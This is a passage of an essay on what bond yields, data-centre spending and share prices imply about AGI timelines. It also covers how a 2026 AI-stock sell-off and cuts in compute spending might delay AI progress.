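There is some evidence against this explanation. If investors had come to see US debt as safer, the price of insurance against an American default should have dropped, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell. The explanation also depends on Congress not using the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

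Models by the economist Caleb Maresca suggest that expecting transformative AI could either raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete to invest because their wealth when the technology arrives determines how much AI labour they will control. This pushes one-year interest rates up to between 10% and 16%. In his later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Many workers in that model expect to lose their wages and can't buy risky assets such as shares, so they put their savings into safe ones. Maresca says that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*.

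Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that unequal gains would weaken the effect on interest rates. But they reply that the rich hold most of the assets, and that growth of 30% a year could hardly leave everyone else behind. The first reply is weaker for government bonds if the people who set bond prices don't own the AI, as in Maresca's model. The second may be right about the long run, but a worker who expects to be unemployed in five years will save more now.

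A fall in yields after an impressive AI release could mean that investors expect less growth, think the government will find it easier to pay its debts, or expect enormous growth from which most people will gain little. Economists would have to work out which explanation is right before anyone could use bond yields to move an AGI forecast earlier or later, let alone pick a year.

### What the data-centre spending implies

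Companies that build data centres are betting more directly on AI than people who buy government bonds. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value, because investors risk losing their money.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to work out what these investors must believe. They add up capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

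| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billion | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

A firm that maximises profit buys equipment until the last unit only just pays for itself. When equipment becomes more productive, the firm wants more of it, and in this model the amount it wants rises in proportion to productivity. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that the spending in 2022 only replaced what had worn out. That puts the original stock at $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the firms spend $2,452 billion on reaching a larger stock and then maintaining it, which makes sense if productivity has risen by a factor of

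$$\frac{2452/620+0.75}{1.75}\approx 2.7.$$

The factor depends a lot on the estimate for 2027, and none of the five firms had given formal guidance for that year. If they spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, the factor would be about 2.4.

Wachter and Wachter give a much wider range for growth, with AI adding 5%, 20% or 58% to GDP by 2030, depending on whether the first jump in productivity is followed by none, one or two more of the same size. The spending supports only the 5% figure. The higher figures come from assuming a 50% chance of another jump in each of two years, a probability they chose because it represents the greatest uncertainty. An extra 5% over seven years is about 0.8% a year, which a very useful technology could produce without being anything like AGI.

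Equipment that lasts about four years also has to earn its cost back quickly. A company that buys a chip in 2026 is betting on demand for computing up to about 2030, and that demand could come from customers using better coding tools. The five firms' plans are also not fully independent of the AI developers' hopes, since the estimate for Amazon is based partly on capacity it has promised to OpenAI and Anthropic.

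The same paper gives another reason for caution about interest rates. In its main example, the safe rate would rise by only about half a percentage point even if AI came to dominate the economy, because people facing a more uncertain future would save more.

### Spending for fear of falling behind

All this assumes that managers judge their investments correctly. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may not, and mention the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s for customers who never came. Managers can also overspend even when they judge the technology correctly. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, each firm invests as though it might win, and together they build more than the market needs.

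Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each firm as if it would be the only survivor. The productivity factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which started from a very small base, so no single company is responsible for the result. But they don't account for the fear of falling behind, because they still treat every dollar as a response to higher productivity. A company that earns $100 billion a year from web search and sees a 20% chance that a rival's AI will take all of it could sensibly spend up to $20 billion a year to remove that risk, even if AI adds nothing to total output. Its accounts would show the same data centres as if it were responding to higher productivity.

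The estimate of 2.7 for what the companies jointly expect could also be too low, because cautious managers may spend too little and a monopoly may hold back capacity to keep prices high. But five rich companies building for overlapping groups of customers look more like racing competitors than a monopoly, so the estimate is probably too high.

### Share prices

Share prices get the most attention in the bubble debate but are probably the worst guide to AGI of the three. A share's price, like the valuations of the startups Altman complained about, depends on who will profit from AI as well as on how much AI will produce. Competition could pass most of the gains on to customers through low prices. Chow and colleagues add that high share prices can only reflect hopes of a good outcome, since shareholders would collect no dividends after a catastrophe. Even a good outcome, they argue, could lower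 share prices by raising the interest rate at which investors discount future profits.

Wachter and Wachter derive a long-run forecast from share prices. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends of about 1% of their share price. If investors require a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute that growth to repeated AI booms. But the 8% includes an assumed five percentage points for the risk of owning shares. If that is cut to three points, expected growth falls below 5%. The dividend figure also leaves out the cash that companies return to shareholders by buying back their own shares. And dividends can outgrow the economy for years if income shifts from workers to shareholders.

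Investors may pay a high price for AI shares because they are afraid of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance, since the shares would do well if AI took away the investors' income. Such an investor can think AGI is unlikely and still pay more than the expected profits would justify, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

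Andrews and Farboodi also ran their test on shares. Around the 30 releases, the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved as they would have around random dates. Nvidia could lose half its value if its customers learned to design their own chips, and that might not delay AGI.

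## The view that a fall in investment would itself delay AGI

A crash in AI shares could delay AGI even if nobody learned anything new about AI from it. Developers need computing power to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better ones, and they pay for it partly with investors' money. If that money ran short, progress would presumably slow.

The growth rate of compute matters more here than the amount. Suppose AGI needed 64 times as much training compute as the best current models. (Nobody knows the real factor, or whether there is one.) If compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

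$$t=\frac{\ln 64}{\ln g},$$

which gives three years for fourfold growth and six for twofold. Fourfold is close to the rate that the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 for the largest models. A short interruption does much less damage. If compute stayed flat for a year and fourfold growth then resumed, the wait would be four years instead of three. So a crash would cost a lot of time only if it left growth lower for good, or at least for many years.

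### How much slower growth would cost

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) using the "time horizon" of AI systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this as the time skilled people need for software tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

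In the model, the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and they may get harder to find over time. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute $R$, then after a short adjustment

$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt}=c\,\frac{d\ln R}{dt},$$

where $c$ is a constant. A fall from fourfold to twofold yearly growth halves the right-hand side, so the time horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

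Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, under which its compute grows at about the old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With this slowdown, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it otherwise would. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need falls in the slow years. OpenAI's projections didn't include a crash, so some delay of this kind could happen even if spending goes as planned, and a crash would make the slowdown start sooner.

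The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. They also found some signs of diminishing returns at the top end. Allowing for these lengthens the delay to one-week tasks from two years to seven, so the size of the delay is much less certain than its direction.

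The main dispute is whether AI can make up for some of the missing compute by doing research itself. Whitfill and colleagues rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper behind the seven-month figure, predicts substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. It predicts that compute limits will slow the trend only "somewhat". Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, also includes a feedback loop in which partial automation of research speeds up the rest.

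Those automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI found that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI researchers could multiply far faster than human staff, so that calculation doesn't establish how much they would offset slower compute growth. Anyone who thinks progress is limited mainly by good ideas should expect a crash to cause a shorter delay. So should anyone who thinks AGI needs an approach quite unlike today's language models, since most of the money is paying for data centres and products based on those models.

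### The bubble case in 2025

Most people who warned of a bubble in 2025 were worried about financial losses and said little about AGI. In July, Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued than the top ten had been in the technology bubble of the 1990s. In October, Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash on the scale of the dotcom crash would cost American households about $20 trillion and foreign investors about $15 trillion.

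Gopinath's estimate matters more for AGI than Sløk's, because it suggests how a fall in share prices could reduce spending on data centres. When households lose wealth, they buy less, so companies advertise less and cut their software budgets. That would reduce the profits that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had been using to buy chips.

Other critics worried about how companies were financing the boom. More of the money was coming from debt, and some of it seemed to be returning to the companies that supplied it. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill data centres with Nvidia's chips. A chip company that funds its customers' purchases can report rising sales without any rise in demand from the people who use AI. If investors lose confidence, the funding and the sales can disappear together.

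The case against this view was that the largest spenders, unlike most dotcom startups, had huge profits from established businesses and more customers than they could serve. That was still partly true a year later. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that revenue at Microsoft's cloud service Azure grew 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. But over the past year Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings or outside money to keep building at the same rate. Some of the demand also comes from AI developers who pay their cloud bills with investors' money, which makes full data centres weaker evidence of lasting demand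 than they seem.

### What has to happen between a crash and a delay

People who say the bubble will burst may mean that share prices will fall, that companies will cut their spending, or that AI progress will stall. Any of these can happen without the others.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote an essay on a possible crash. One reader thought a burst bubble would slow AI much more than the dotcom crash had slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on exponential growth in both investment and the number of people joining the field. Todd agreed that progress would slow a lot if investment in compute fell significantly and stayed low. But he thought shares could crash without much of a fall in investment, since the biggest spenders' revenues don't rise and fall much with the economy. He added that this had become less plausible since he wrote the essay, because the companies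 had begun to spend much more relative to their revenue and more of the investment relied on debt.

Todd also pointed out that past investment had already "baked in" a lot of future compute. If companies cut spending, the effects might take a couple of years to appear, and by then new advances might have attracted new money. This persuaded the reader that a spiral of lower investment and weaker models was less likely.

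On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, the five largest spenders' stock of equipment would grow by 59% in 2026, from about $900 billion to $1,430 billion. If they then halved their spending in 2027, to about $380 billion, they would buy slightly more than they needed to replace what wore out, and the stock would grow by 1% to 2%. AI developers would still have as much equipment as before, and somewhat more compute, because newer chips do more per dollar. But nearly all the growth would be gone, and progress in Whitfill and colleagues' model depends on that growth.

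Todd's delay of a couple of years is still plausible, because companies can't easily cancel half-built data centres and developers need time to train models on new chips. A wave of bankruptcies might help the surviving developers for a while by letting them rent compute cheaply, but eventually they would need somebody to pay for more compute.

Because several things have to go wrong, the expected delay is much shorter than the worst case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone sees a 50% chance of a crash, a 50% chance that a crash would cause a long cut in spending, and a four-year delay if it did. Their expected delay is

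$$0.5\times0.5\times4=1\ \text{year}.$$

### When stalled progress causes the crash

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has warned that an unforeseen obstacle in AI research could cause a financial collapse, because people putting trillions into AI are counting on steady advances. In that case, the obstacle would already have delayed AGI before any share price moved. The crash would then delay it further by reducing the money available to get past the obstacle.

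The cause of a crash therefore determines how much it should change a forecast. A blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would hurt both AI shares and AI progress. If one large company gave up on language models, its suppliers' shares would fall, but its rivals might carry on as before. A rise in interest rates could make data centres harder to finance, but it would not be evidence about the models. Only a crash that followed disappointing research results would suggest that AGI was harder to build than investors had thought, and a forecaster who followed the research would already have seen most of that evidence.

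### The state of the boom in December 2026

Share prices had fallen a long way by early December 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its October record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The Democrats had just done well in the midterm elections, and investors feared tougher scrutiny of data centres. UBS analysts quoted in Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) thought that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity due in 2028. So this fall was at least partly a reaction to the prospect of slower growth in compute.

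On 20 November the Nasdaq lost another 5.28%, which wiped out its gains for the year, and Nvidia fell 14%, as Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reported. The Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was briefly more than 20% below its recent high. (After the dotcom bubble burst, the Nasdaq Composite lost more than three-quarters of its value.)

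AI shares dropped again on 4 December. Reports that OpenAI's quarterly revenue was nearly 20% below target added to worries that AI would not earn enough to justify the spending, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). But Nvidia, which lost 7.8%, also faced an expected delay to its quarterly report and a Senate hearing about chips that may have been diverted, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

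Lenders had become wary of the weaker borrowers. CoreWeave buys AI chips and rents them out, and it had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June. It issued bonds that month at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October they were yielding about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record 1,314 basis points on 25 November, or $1.3 million a year to insure $10 million. Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*, converts this into a probability. On the usual assumption that lenders recover 40% of their money, the chance of default over five years is

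$$1-e^{-5\times0.1314/0.6}\approx 67\%,$$

which is close to Prior's figure. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for the danger of being wrong. CoreWeave's managers said that a $104 billion backlog of orders could cover its debt commitments, but EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) notes that part of this depends on having the capacity to deliver.

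Money was still available to a leading developer. In the middle of the sell-off, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company, which also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The public offering price was above the range Anthropic had suggested and valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, but Anthropic already had the cash (Radar Digital, *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%*, 2026). All seven private buyers make chips or rent out computing power, so the worry about circular deals applies to their $26 billion but much less to the public offering, which was more than three times as large.

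Spending by the largest companies was still rising. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Their combined plans for the whole year slipped from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October, after Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion solely because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which left at most $225 billion for the last quarter. That would be about 7% more than in the third quarter, when spending rose 22% from the second. Growth may therefore have been slowing before any company announced a real cut.

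Many investors expected investment to fall. Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers between 6 and 12 November, according to Eastmoney's *BofA global fund manager survey* (2026, in Chinese). A record 38% said companies were overinvesting, according to Eastmoney's *BofA fund manager survey* (2026, in Chinese). Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026, in Russian) reported that the share who called an AI bubble the biggest risk rose from 23% to 34% in a month. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reported that 52% expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months, while only 16% wanted companies to invest more. These answers reflect the mood just after a bad week for AI shares. But companies that need to sell shares or bonds to pay for data centres can't ignore what fund managers want.

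Only one of the three events, the fall in share prices, had clearly happened by 5 December 2026. The spending figures stop in September, before the worst of the selling, so companies may have begun to cut back since then. There was no sign that AI progress had stalled. Anthropic published Claude Fable 5.2's Remote Labor Index score in the same month that the Nasdaq lost its gains for the year. But that result is weak evidence of the sell-off's effect, because developers had paid for the compute behind it long before November.
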